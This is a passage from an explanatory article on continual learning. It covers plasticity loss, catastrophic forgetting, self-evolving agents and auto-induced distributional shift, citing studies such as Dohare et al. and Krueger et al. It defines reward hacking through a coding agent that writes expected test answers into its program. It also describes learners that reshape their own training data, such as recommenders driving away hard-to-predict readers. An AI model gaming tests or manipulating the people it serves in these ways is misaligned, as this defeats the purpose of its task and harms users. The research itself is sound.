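The mentor must also follow a fixed policy and answer before the agent acts. That is plausible when a surgeon supervises a surgical robot, but less so when the agent is a program that takes many actions per second. And the agent has to notice when it needs help. The proofs assume that it measures the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues call building such a detector a major open problem. An agent that mistakes a new situation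 for a familiar one will act without asking for help.

Cohen and colleagues also considered having the mentor watch the agent and block dangerous actions. They think this is better if the mentor can recognise the danger, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But in a complex environment, a mentor may never take a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger when the agent begins it. Copying the mentor keeps the agent away from such sequences even when the mentor wouldn't know to block them.

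A continual learner may also keep running after its mentor is no longer available. Plaut and colleagues would like agents to learn caution from harm short of catastrophe, as a person does after a bad case of food poisoning, but their model does not yet include this kind of learning.

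## Losing the ability to learn, and forgetting

A continual learner that never enters a trap can still fail because long training can harm its network. Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after earlier training. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills caused by learning later ones. A network can have either problem without the other.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) produced plasticity loss without forgetting in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Their network learned to tell apart five kinds of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. The training data always included every kind introduced so far, so the network ended up no worse at the early kinds than at the late ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 kinds it fell behind, and by 100 its accuracy was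 5% lower.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) report the opposite case in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They trained a language model first on chemistry questions and then on calling software tools. With one choice of training settings, the model reached 64% on the tool test, which would look like a success on its own, but it had forgotten much of the chemistry.

### Why both stay hidden when training ends early

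An episodic learner normally stops training before either problem matters. Once its weights are frozen, it can't forget anything, and it no longer has to learn. In an experiment described below, a simulated robot improved for about 3 million steps and later could not walk. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have had a good policy and seen no sign of the later collapse. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur over a few tasks.

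Developers usually avoid both problems later on, too, by discarding the old network when a lot of new data arrives and training a new one on the old and new data together. This resets the weights, and the old data guards against forgetting. An agent trained in repeated episodes also keeps returning to the same early situations and practising them. A continual learner's weights are never reset, and it may not meet an early situation again for a very long time.

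Resetting the world does not by itself prevent plasticity loss. Most of the reinforcement learning experiments in this section return the world to a start state after every episode, but the network still deteriorates because its weights carry over from one episode to the next.

### Two thousand tasks and a slippery floor

Psychologists first showed plasticity loss in small networks around 2000. Shibhansh Dohare, Rupam Mahmood, Richard Sutton and others at the University of Alberta demonstrated it systematically in modern networks, in a preprint that first appeared in 2023. The revised version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024), used a long series of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learned to distinguish two classes, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 images, and then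 classified 200 new ones. The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones, and a fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well.

Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The team averaged 30 runs and tried many designs and settings. The choice affected when the decline began, but accuracy dropped severely across a wide range of them. The largest of the three step sizes they plotted did best on the first two tasks but eventually fell below the linear network, so a setting chosen on a short test can be bad for a long run.

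The 2024 paper, published in *Nature*, added a reinforcement learning task called Slippery Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to move forward quickly without wasting effort. Every 2 million steps, the friction between its feet and the floor changes, and the robot has to adjust its gait. The robot learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that developers also use to train language models. On average over 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change in friction and then got worse and worse. Retuning Adam, the routine that sets the size of each weight update, reduced the decline but did not stop it.

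Dohare and colleagues then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps, so the task never changed. PPO's average performance rose for about 3 million steps, then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing in every episode.

L2 regularisation, an old technique that uses a penalty to pull all weights towards zero, worked well in most of these tests. With it, the ImageNet network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that lasting learning requires "a random, non-gradient component", since the penalty adds nothing random. On the constant-friction task, however, the penalty made the weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of walking.

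### What changes inside the network

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the decline, and four come up most often.

Some units go dormant. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. Such a unit outputs zero for every example if training pushes its input below zero on all of them. The gradient that indicates how to change the unit's incoming weights is then also zero, so ordinary training cannot revive the unit.

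Weights also tend to grow over a long run. An update of a given size changes a large weight by a smaller proportion, which may slow learning, particularly in networks that use layer normalisation to rescale their signals.

A third change is a fall in the rank of the learned features, meaning that the units come to duplicate one another. Suppose a network processes $N$ inputs and a researcher records the activity of the $D$ units in its last hidden layer. The result is an $N \times D$ matrix. Its singular values $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$ measure how strongly the features vary in each independent direction. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, define the rank as the smallest $k$ for which

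$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D} s_j^2} > 0.99.$$

If 500 units all rise and fall together, the rank is 1, and the output layer has only one feature to work with.

The remaining explanation concerns the loss landscape, the network's error pictured as a height above every possible setting of its weights. Sharpness is the landscape's curvature in its most curved direction. Gradient descent tends to become unstable when its step size exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, so a step size that was safe early in training may overshoot later if the sharpness has increased.

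All four changes often accompany plasticity loss, which makes it hard to tell causes from symptoms. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents in small mazes with several remedies. Agents with larger weights and more dead units lost more plasticity. When they put five measures into one statistical model, weight size still predicted performance on the training mazes, but the number of dead units did not. Dead units may therefore be partly a by-product of growing weights.

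### Continual backpropagation

A new network starts with small random weights, which give its units varied features. Ordinary training adds none of this variety, so Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps adding a little more by occasionally replacing a little-used unit with a new random one.

The algorithm scores each hidden unit by its utility, a running average of how much it contributes to the next layer. With $h_i$ for the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ for its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer, the update is

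$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\, u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

where $\eta = 0.99$. A very active unit still scores low if its outgoing weights are close to zero. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The algorithm updates all weights by ordinary gradient descent.
2. It adds one to the age of every hidden unit and updates the unit's utility.
3. In each layer, it counts the units older than a maturity threshold $m$, multiplies this number by a replacement rate $\rho$, and adds the result to a running total.
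4. When the total passes 1, it replaces the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the total. The replacement gets random incoming weights, outgoing weights of zero, and an age and utility of zero.

A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it does not disturb what the network already does. The unit also starts with the lowest possible utility, so without the maturity threshold the algorithm would immediately replace it again.

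Replacements are rare. In the experiment with 100 kinds of picture, the last hidden layer had 512 units and $\rho$ was $10^{-5}$, so about one unit was replaced every 200 updates. This was enough to remove the plasticity loss completely. The method also performed best on the ImageNet tasks. In Slippery Ant, Dohare and colleagues had to combine it with a slight L2 penalty, because otherwise the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

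Sutton has since called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the page for a podcast interview. The *Nature* experiments don't establish that, because they either kept the old classes in the training data or measured only the newest task. The utility score might make forgetting worse. With $\eta = 0.99$, it mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, so a unit that matters only for a task from long ago gets a low score and becomes a candidate for replacement.

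### Policy collapse on an unchanged task

PPO's collapse at constant friction is less surprising given that the network's training data changes even when the environment's rules don't. As the policy improves, the agent reaches new states and earns different rewards.

PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and then makes several passes over it. For each recorded action $a$ in state $s$, it estimates the advantage $\hat{A}$, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. It then adjusts the new policy to maximise the average of

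$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Once a good action has become more likely by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, that example stops contributing to the update. This clipping is meant to prevent sudden, destructive changes to the policy.

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, none of which changed during training. Feature rank declined in five of the six games, and performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. The decline came earlier when agents made more passes over each batch.

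In the game Phoenix, every unit in the last hidden layer eventually died, so the output no longer depended on the screen. The agent chose among its actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation. Tests on copies of the network showed that as it collapsed, it also became much worse at fitting arbitrary new targets, which is why further training did not rescue the policy.

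Clipping failed to prevent this because it can only stop each example from pushing its own action's probability further. Updates for other examples can still move that probability. When the features for different states are nearly identical, an update meant for one state also changes the policy in many others. Moalla and colleagues found that low rank and ineffective clipping made each other worse. Penalizing changes in the inputs to the last hidden layer reduced the problem.

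Juliani and Ash found that even new examples of the same task can impair an agent's learning. In one condition, they started each round by replacing all 100 mazes with new ones from the same random generator. Agents that kept their weights did worse over successive rounds than agents whose weights were reset each time. L2 regularisation helped, as did a related penalty that pulls the weights back towards their initial values. Other remedies failed, including resetting only the final layer. Plasticity injection, which had worked for other algorithms, did worse than no remedy.

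Missing information may also explain some of what looks like a failure to keep learning. In *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), an agent collects mushrooms in an endless grid world with no episodes and sees only the squares around it. Agents without memory lost plasticity, and the usual remedies helped only somewhat. Giving the agents a simple memory of past observations, or a network that carries information forward from step to step, helped more. But even the agents with memory did worse than a simple search routine.

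### The shrinking spread of a policy

Robots usually need continuous actions, such as how much force to apply at a joint. A PPO agent often draws these from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The network computes the mean $\mu(s)$ for the current state $s$, and a separate learned number $\sigma$ sets the spread. A large $\sigma$ makes the agent try varied actions, and $\sigma$ tends to shrink during training.

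According to Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, this shrinkage can itself cause plasticity loss. If $J$ describes how the mean responds to changes in the weights $\phi$, then

$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\sigma}J^{\top}\xi, \qquad \xi = \frac{a-\mu(s)}{\sigma}.$$

While the policy changes slowly, $\xi$ stays at a typical size of about 1, so the gradient grows as $1/\sigma$. Grieco and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the sharpness of the loss landscape grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about ten times larger and the landscape about a hundred times sharper. Intuitively, when the spread is tiny, a small shift in the mean makes a previously likely action almost impossible.

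To check this, they trained a simulated robot arm and reset $\sigma$ to its starting value every 500 rounds of training. Gradient size and sharpness changed with $\sigma$ at close to the predicted rates.

They also repeated Slippery Ant with 100 runs per method and recorded $\sigma$. The reward collapsed when $\sigma$ did, and every remedy that worked kept $\sigma$ from collapsing. They then gave standard PPO no remedy except the $\sigma$ schedule from a successful run with L2 regularisation, and it did about as well as that run. Shrinking the step size in line with $\sigma^2$ also prevented the collapse, but the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, while the other methods reached about 4,000.

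This challenges the case for continual backpropagation in Slippery Ant. Dohare and colleagues scored the agents with their random variation on, so differences in $\sigma$ affected the scores. With the variation off, continual backpropagation scored 20% lower than either L2 regularisation or the copied schedule.

Grieco and colleagues also locked one joint of a trained arm and let it adapt. When they raised the policy's randomness, $\sigma$, once at the start, the arm solved the altered task within 100 rounds of training. The resulting policy also did better on a real arm over 50 target positions, though they tried only one policy per method there. The finding fits the Reacher experiments described earlier, where raising the policy's randomness got a stuck arm moving again.

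This explanation doesn't cover every case. An image classifier has no $\sigma$, so the ImageNet decline must have another cause. The collapse that Moalla and colleagues describe also ends with a policy that is too random rather than too narrow. "Loss of plasticity" probably names several different failures that look alike from outside.

### Forgetting in text

Self-evolving agents that rewrite only their memory and instructions leave the model's weights alone, so those weights cannot lose plasticity or forget. The text can still go wrong. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested three methods on the same frozen model, Gemini 3.6 Flash:

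- ReasoningBank saves a lesson after each task and later retrieves the one whose task most resembles the current request.
- GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the prompt that the agent uses for every task.
- Meta-Harness edits the prompt, the memory and skill files and the controlling code, and keeps an edit only if it improves accuracy on a validation set.

The tasks came in blocks of 50, and nobody told the agent when a block ended. Let $A[t,k]$ be accuracy on unseen tasks from group $k$ after $t$ training tasks, and $B_k$ the accuracy before any learning. If group $k$'s block ends at $\tau_k$ and the whole stream at $T$, then

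$$P_k = A[\tau_k,k] - B_k, \qquad F_k = \max(0,\ A[\tau_k,k]-A[T,k]).$$

$P_k$, the study's measure of plasticity, is what the agent gained during the block, and $F_k$ is what it forgot afterwards. A third measure, interference $I_k$, is the average amount by which accuracy on group $k$ fell below $B_k$ before that group's block began. Stability is $-(I_k+F_k)$, so zero is the best possible score. The table lists average plasticity, then average stability, in percentage points.

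| Kind of shift | What changes between blocks | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The database the agent queries | 0.7 / −1.1 | 1.7 / −4.8 | −2.0 / −0.3 |
| Workflow | Whether the agent should ask the user for missing details | 8.5 / −4.8 | 11.0 / −6.5 | 3.8 / −0.5 |
| Domain | The whole environment and its possible actions | 1.1 / −0.4 | 4.7 / −2.4 | 4.2 / −3.1 |
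| Compound | Topic, then domain, then workflow | 3.1 / −1.4 | 7.5 / −3.3 | 2.9 / −4.4 |
| Average | | 3.3 / −1.9 | 6.2 / −4.3 | 2.2 / −2.1 |

On average, all three methods ended ahead of the unmodified agent, GEPA by 3.7 points, ReasoningBank by 2.5 and Meta-Harness by 1.4. GEPA learned the most within each block but also lost the most outside it. Meta-Harness looks stable in the first two rows mainly because it rejected at least half of its candidate edits. When Chen and colleagues made it accept the best candidate every time, its stability fell to −3.1 and −5.5.

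GEPA forgot earlier lessons by overwriting them. When the compound stream moved from databases to other software tools, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice (3,386 characters) into one (1,034 characters). By the end, a 4-point gain on one database had disappeared. The worst losses came when similar requests needed opposite behaviour. In one block, users left out necessary details, and GEPA's agent learned to ask for them in 29.8% of cases, up from a few per cent. In the next block, users supplied all the details, and asking questions lowered the score. Afterwards, the agent asked in only 11.2% of the cases that needed a question, and its gain on those tasks fell from 15.5 points to 2.5.

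ReasoningBank never overwrites a lesson, but it can retrieve the wrong one. It forgot nothing when the blocks came from very different domains. In the workflow stream, however, both kinds of request used nearly the same words. By the end, ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson from the other block for 52% of the tasks with missing details, and its gain on those tasks fell from 12.5 points to 4.5.

The study provides less evidence about plasticity loss in the sense used so far, because $P_k$ measures how much an agent gains in a block, not whether that ability fades over a long life, and the longest stream had only 200 tasks. However, one result suggests that crowding could become a problem. When Chen and colleagues mixed the compound stream's four groups instead of presenting them in blocks, GEPA's final gain was only 0.9 points, compared with 5.8 in blocks, because rules competed for space in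 the same prompt.

### Do large pretrained models lose plasticity?

Most of the networks in the *Nature* experiments were tiny by current standards, and larger ones lose plasticity later. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that encodes words. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens (word fragments) from each of eight languages in turn, then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded it.

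At first, learning other languages made the larger models better at picking up Vietnamese. Eventually every model started to get worse at it. With $P$ for the number of parameters, the turning point came after roughly

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. A model ten times larger therefore lasts almost seven times longer. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extrapolate to about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach its turning point after about 80 trillion tokens, but that is more than 300 times the size of the largest model they tested.

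The turning point marks only where learning starts to get worse. The effect was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it. Three of the smaller models showed it even with all eight languages mixed from the start, so abrupt changes of task are not necessary to cause it.

None of the usual explanations fitted every model. The model with 106 million parameters got worse at learning while its average weight shrank. In the 12-million-parameter model, whose ability to learn declined the most, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

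Reinforcement learning after pretraining can do damage much faster. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and then on checking facts across several documents. Its accuracy on the second task fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run. Starting with physics instead of mathematics did less harm. In another run, where the task changed every 200 steps, the model gained only 2.6 points on its second task, predicting the output of code.

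A lack of useful data may explain results like these better than weights that cannot change. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so if every attempt fails, it has nothing to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, found a related problem in models after too much supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. These models were over-confident in their choice of words and had sharp loss landscapes, and later reinforcement learning improved them little. This combination resembles the narrow policies that Grieco and colleagues studied in robots.

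Tiwari and colleagues reduced the problem by storing part of what each task teaches in the prompt, so that the weights had to change less. With this method, the gain on the code task rose from 2.6 to 21.3 points. They used GEPA to rewrite the prompts. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GEPA overwrote its own advice, so over a longer run some of the forgetting might move from the weights to the prompts.

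### Which kind of training forgets less

For language models, there is more evidence about forgetting, and much of it compares supervised fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left old skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them.

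Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and a model learning from its own attempts tends to find one close to what it already does. Example answers from elsewhere can pull it much further away. They measure this distance by the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on the new task:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

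Here $x$ is a question and $y$ is an answer. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task, and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose correct example answers for the image task that were as close as possible to the original network's own, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests the distance matters more than the type of training.

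*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised training, but finds a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so KL divergence may not fully explain the difference. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. The theoretical analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that supervised training reinforces only the strategies in its examples, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works. On that account, how much a model forgets depends on who wrote the examples. A Gemma model forgot more than a Qwen model when both learned from the answers of a larger Qwen model.

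Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the gap comes from poor tuning. When they lowered the learning rate and the batch size, supervised fine-tuning kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities and scored 1.03 points lower on the tool test, a difference of about one question out of 97. In a second comparison, on a Llama model, supervised fine-tuning with a gentler setting matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. A low learning rate may work partly because it also keeps the model close to where it started.

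This helps developers who fine-tune a model once or twice. It is less useful for a continual learner, because Joshi and colleagues found the gentle settings by training many copies from the same starting point and testing each one on its old skills. An agent in a single unbroken run has to commit to its settings before anyone can measure what they make it forget.

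## Agents that change their own training data

Even a network that keeps its plasticity and forgets nothing depends on the data it learns from, and a continual learner influences those data. What a recommender shows today affects what people click tomorrow, and those clicks become training data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data an algorithm receives, caused by its own behaviour.

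A shift in the data is auto-induced if it would not have happened without the algorithm. Suppose a program that predicts car crashes has learned from summer driving and then encounters snowy roads. The weather caused this shift, so it is not auto-induced. If the program also sounds an alarm, drivers brake, fewer crashes follow, and the predictions turn out false because people acted on them. This shift is auto-induced, but it is harmless because the alarm is meant to prevent crashes.

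Even a harmless shift can mislead whoever trains the next model. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on the prediction and gave them less care would remove the reason for the lower risk.

A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can cause a harmful shift in its audience. Inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate readers, who are harder to predict. Accuracy then rises, even though the recommender is no better at predicting any given reader. It can also change what the remaining readers want, because people who have seen a story are more inclined to believe similar ones.

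Reward hacking means gaining measured reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, whether or not later data change. An agent can both hack its reward and change its own training data, as the news recommender does, but either can happen alone. The crash alarm changes its data without hacking its reward, while a coding agent that writes the expected test answers into its program hacks its reward without affecting which tasks it gets next.

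### How a small deviation grows or dies out

How far such a loop runs depends on its gain. Let $d_t$ be the size of a deviation after $t$ rounds of acting and retraining, for example how much a recommender overrates its viewers' interest in football. If each round multiplies the deviation by a constant $g$, then

$$d_{t+1} = g\,d_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_t = g^t d_0.$$

After 20 rounds, the deviation has shrunk to about 1% of its original size with $g = 0.8$ and grown about 38-fold with $g = 1.2$. After one round the two loops differ much less, and ordinary noise in the clicks can hide the difference if the deviation is small.

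Resetting both the viewers and the weights every five rounds would keep a deviation with a gain of 1.2 per round below 2.5 times its original size. This is easy to do in a simulator. A real audience cannot be reset, so the deviation keeps growing until something else limits it, such as the number of viewers left to influence.

### Stable points and good points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

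Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data that result from using that model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss, or error, on an example $z$. Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is a stable point if retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is therefore an upper limit on the gain. It has three ingredients:

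- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the world, meaning how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit.
- $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, the gain is below 1 and retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. If a model forecasts 0, its new training data contain only ones, so retraining changes its forecast to 1. The next data contain only zeros, so retraining changes the forecast back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the convergence guarantee disappears if any of its assumptions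 fails. The loss of a neural network generally lacks the curvature that the guarantee requires.

A stable point is the best model for the data it produces, but another model might have a lower loss on its own data. The model with the lowest loss on the data it produces is the performative optimum. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, a forecast of $0.5+\theta$ for heads makes the true chance of heads $0.7 + 0.25\,\theta$.

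| | Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Performative optimum | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal forecast overstates the coin's bias by ten percentage points, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it. The news recommender gains accuracy in much the same way. "Optimal" here means only that the measured loss is low, and a designer might well prefer the forecast that matches the coin's actual probability.

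When feedback is weak, the distance between stable points and optima is small, at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. When feedback is stronger, retraining can converge to a stable point that is the worst model of all, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) demonstrates. For example, let the loss be $\tfrac12\theta^2 - z\theta$, and suppose that deploying the model makes $z = 0.8\,\theta$. For any fixed $z$, the best choice is $\theta = z$, so each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8. Because this gain is below 1, the model settles at 0. But since $z$ changes with $\theta$, the deployed model's loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2 - 0.8\,\theta^2 = -0.3\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0.

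The framework also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. This assumption fails for a real audience, because people's tastes do not revert when someone restores the model's old weights.

### Incentives that a learner misses

Perdomo and colleagues study learners that treat each round's data as given. Such a learner may cause a shift in its data, but not in order to score better. Krueger and colleagues ask when a learner would cause a shift for that purpose, and distinguish four conditions of an incentive.

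| The incentive is | Meaning | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The behaviour would improve measured performance | Some readers are easier to predict, so accuracy would rise if the others left |
| Hidden | The learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training | Training never connects today's articles with who returns next week |
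| Revealed | The learner would pick it up, given enough capacity and training | Someone compares recommenders after several weeks and copies the most accurate |
| Pursued | The learner actually does it | The recommender drives unpredictable readers away |

A learner may not pursue an incentive that has been revealed to it, because the behaviour is too hard to learn or the training is too short. So if the behaviour doesn't appear in a realistic test, the incentive may still have been revealed. Krueger and colleagues avoided this problem by building two "unit tests" so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

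In one test, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero and the penalty is squared error, so 0 is the most accurate guess for each. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. This guess raises the expected error now by at least 0.25 and lowers the expected error at the next step by the first number's variance. A program fails the test to the extent that it makes such guesses.

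The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The table gives the reward at each step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

In a test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns the agent half a point more now but lowers its reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so that only the present reward should count, and the agent passes the test by defecting. Cooperation is the unwanted behavior here because it means giving up reward now to change the agent's own future situation.

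Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Short-sightedness hid the incentive, as the designers intended.

### How an outer loop reveals them

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning algorithms that trains many learners in parallel. At a fixed interval of training steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners were as short-sighted as before, and performance was measured the same way. With large populations, they now often failed both tests.

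An outer loop can reward results over a longer period than each learner optimises for. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop's selection step with an algorithm that maximised total reward over the interval between updates, agents cooperated only if that interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training caused failures even with an interval of one step, so looking further ahead can't fully explain them. They also occur because an agent's current policy is evidence of what it did on the previous step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated then too, so it receives a reward of 0, while a habitual defector receives −0.5. A procedure that compares their latest rewards therefore favours the cooperator, even though either agent would get a higher reward on that step by defecting than by cooperating.

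The same confusion can occur without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed the prisoner's dilemma in 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of zero. Krueger and colleagues got this result only with specially chosen starting conditions; otherwise the agent always learned to defect.

One experiment tested what a revealed incentive might do in practice, using a toy news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked the top article, and their interest in its topic always grew. Over 20 trials, accuracy rose faster with population-based training than without it, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

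The simulation was built to contain these shifts, so it can't show how strong they are on a real news site. It tests whether selection makes them worse, and the result depended on the learners' accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, learners under selection caused less shift than ordinary ones, and above it they caused more. These results held only when the mix of readers was roughly even at the start and the audience's make-up changed faster than its interests.

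An episode protects against such incentives in two ways. The world reset erases any shift before the agent can benefit from it, and the objective excludes rewards that arrive after the episode ends. A recommender that counts clicks per visit has only the second protection, because its viewers do not reset. Suppose its operator runs twenty versions for a month, each on its own group of viewers, and keeps the one that gets the most clicks in the last week. A version that happened to make its viewers easier to please has an advantage, even though no version was designed to change them. The selection therefore rewards lasting changes in viewers, which the per-visit objective left out. In a simulator that fully reset the world after each visit, no such change would last long enough to affect the selection.

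Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. $N$ learners rotate through $N$ copies of the environment after every step, so if a learner changes its environment for later benefit, the next learner gets that benefit. In the unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

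In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce either kind of shift. Without population-based training, it mostly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because its copies diverge and come to need different recommendations. This is a serious limitation, since audiences would also diverge in real use.

### A sleep reminder that increased night viewing

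Outsiders rarely observe such a loop on a real platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. About 18% of these users received a clip, compared with 2% of the others.

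During the week of the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. The overall difference faded after the sixth week, but night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth. Over those eight weeks, the effect on night use shrank by an average of about 15% per week (a gain of about 0.85).

Luo and colleagues believe the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity-related content, and so had little evidence that they liked it. The clips provided that evidence, and the algorithm changed those users' feeds. In the following weeks, the share of recommendations rose for games and anime and fell for books, cars and news. Most of the categories that gained were ones that fans of celebrity content had already tended to see. Live streams, which the recommender does not control, gained no viewing time.

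The case is only suggestive, because nobody observed the algorithm's update directly and Luo and colleagues can't rule out that the clips worked partly as advertising. Their estimates imply that users who saw a clip because of the boost nearly doubled their night viewing, a surprisingly large effect for one video of about thirty seconds. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only about 0.6% in its share of recommendations after the campaign, compared with almost 4% for games. But the recommender also learns from data pooled across users, so the control group's feeds may have shifted too, in which case the comparison would understate the effect.

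*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* describes a possible feedback loop on the social network X. Democrats often reply to posts that conflict with their values, and the algorithm appears to learn from these replies and show them more such posts. This mechanism still needs a causal test.

### Models that learn from their own outputs

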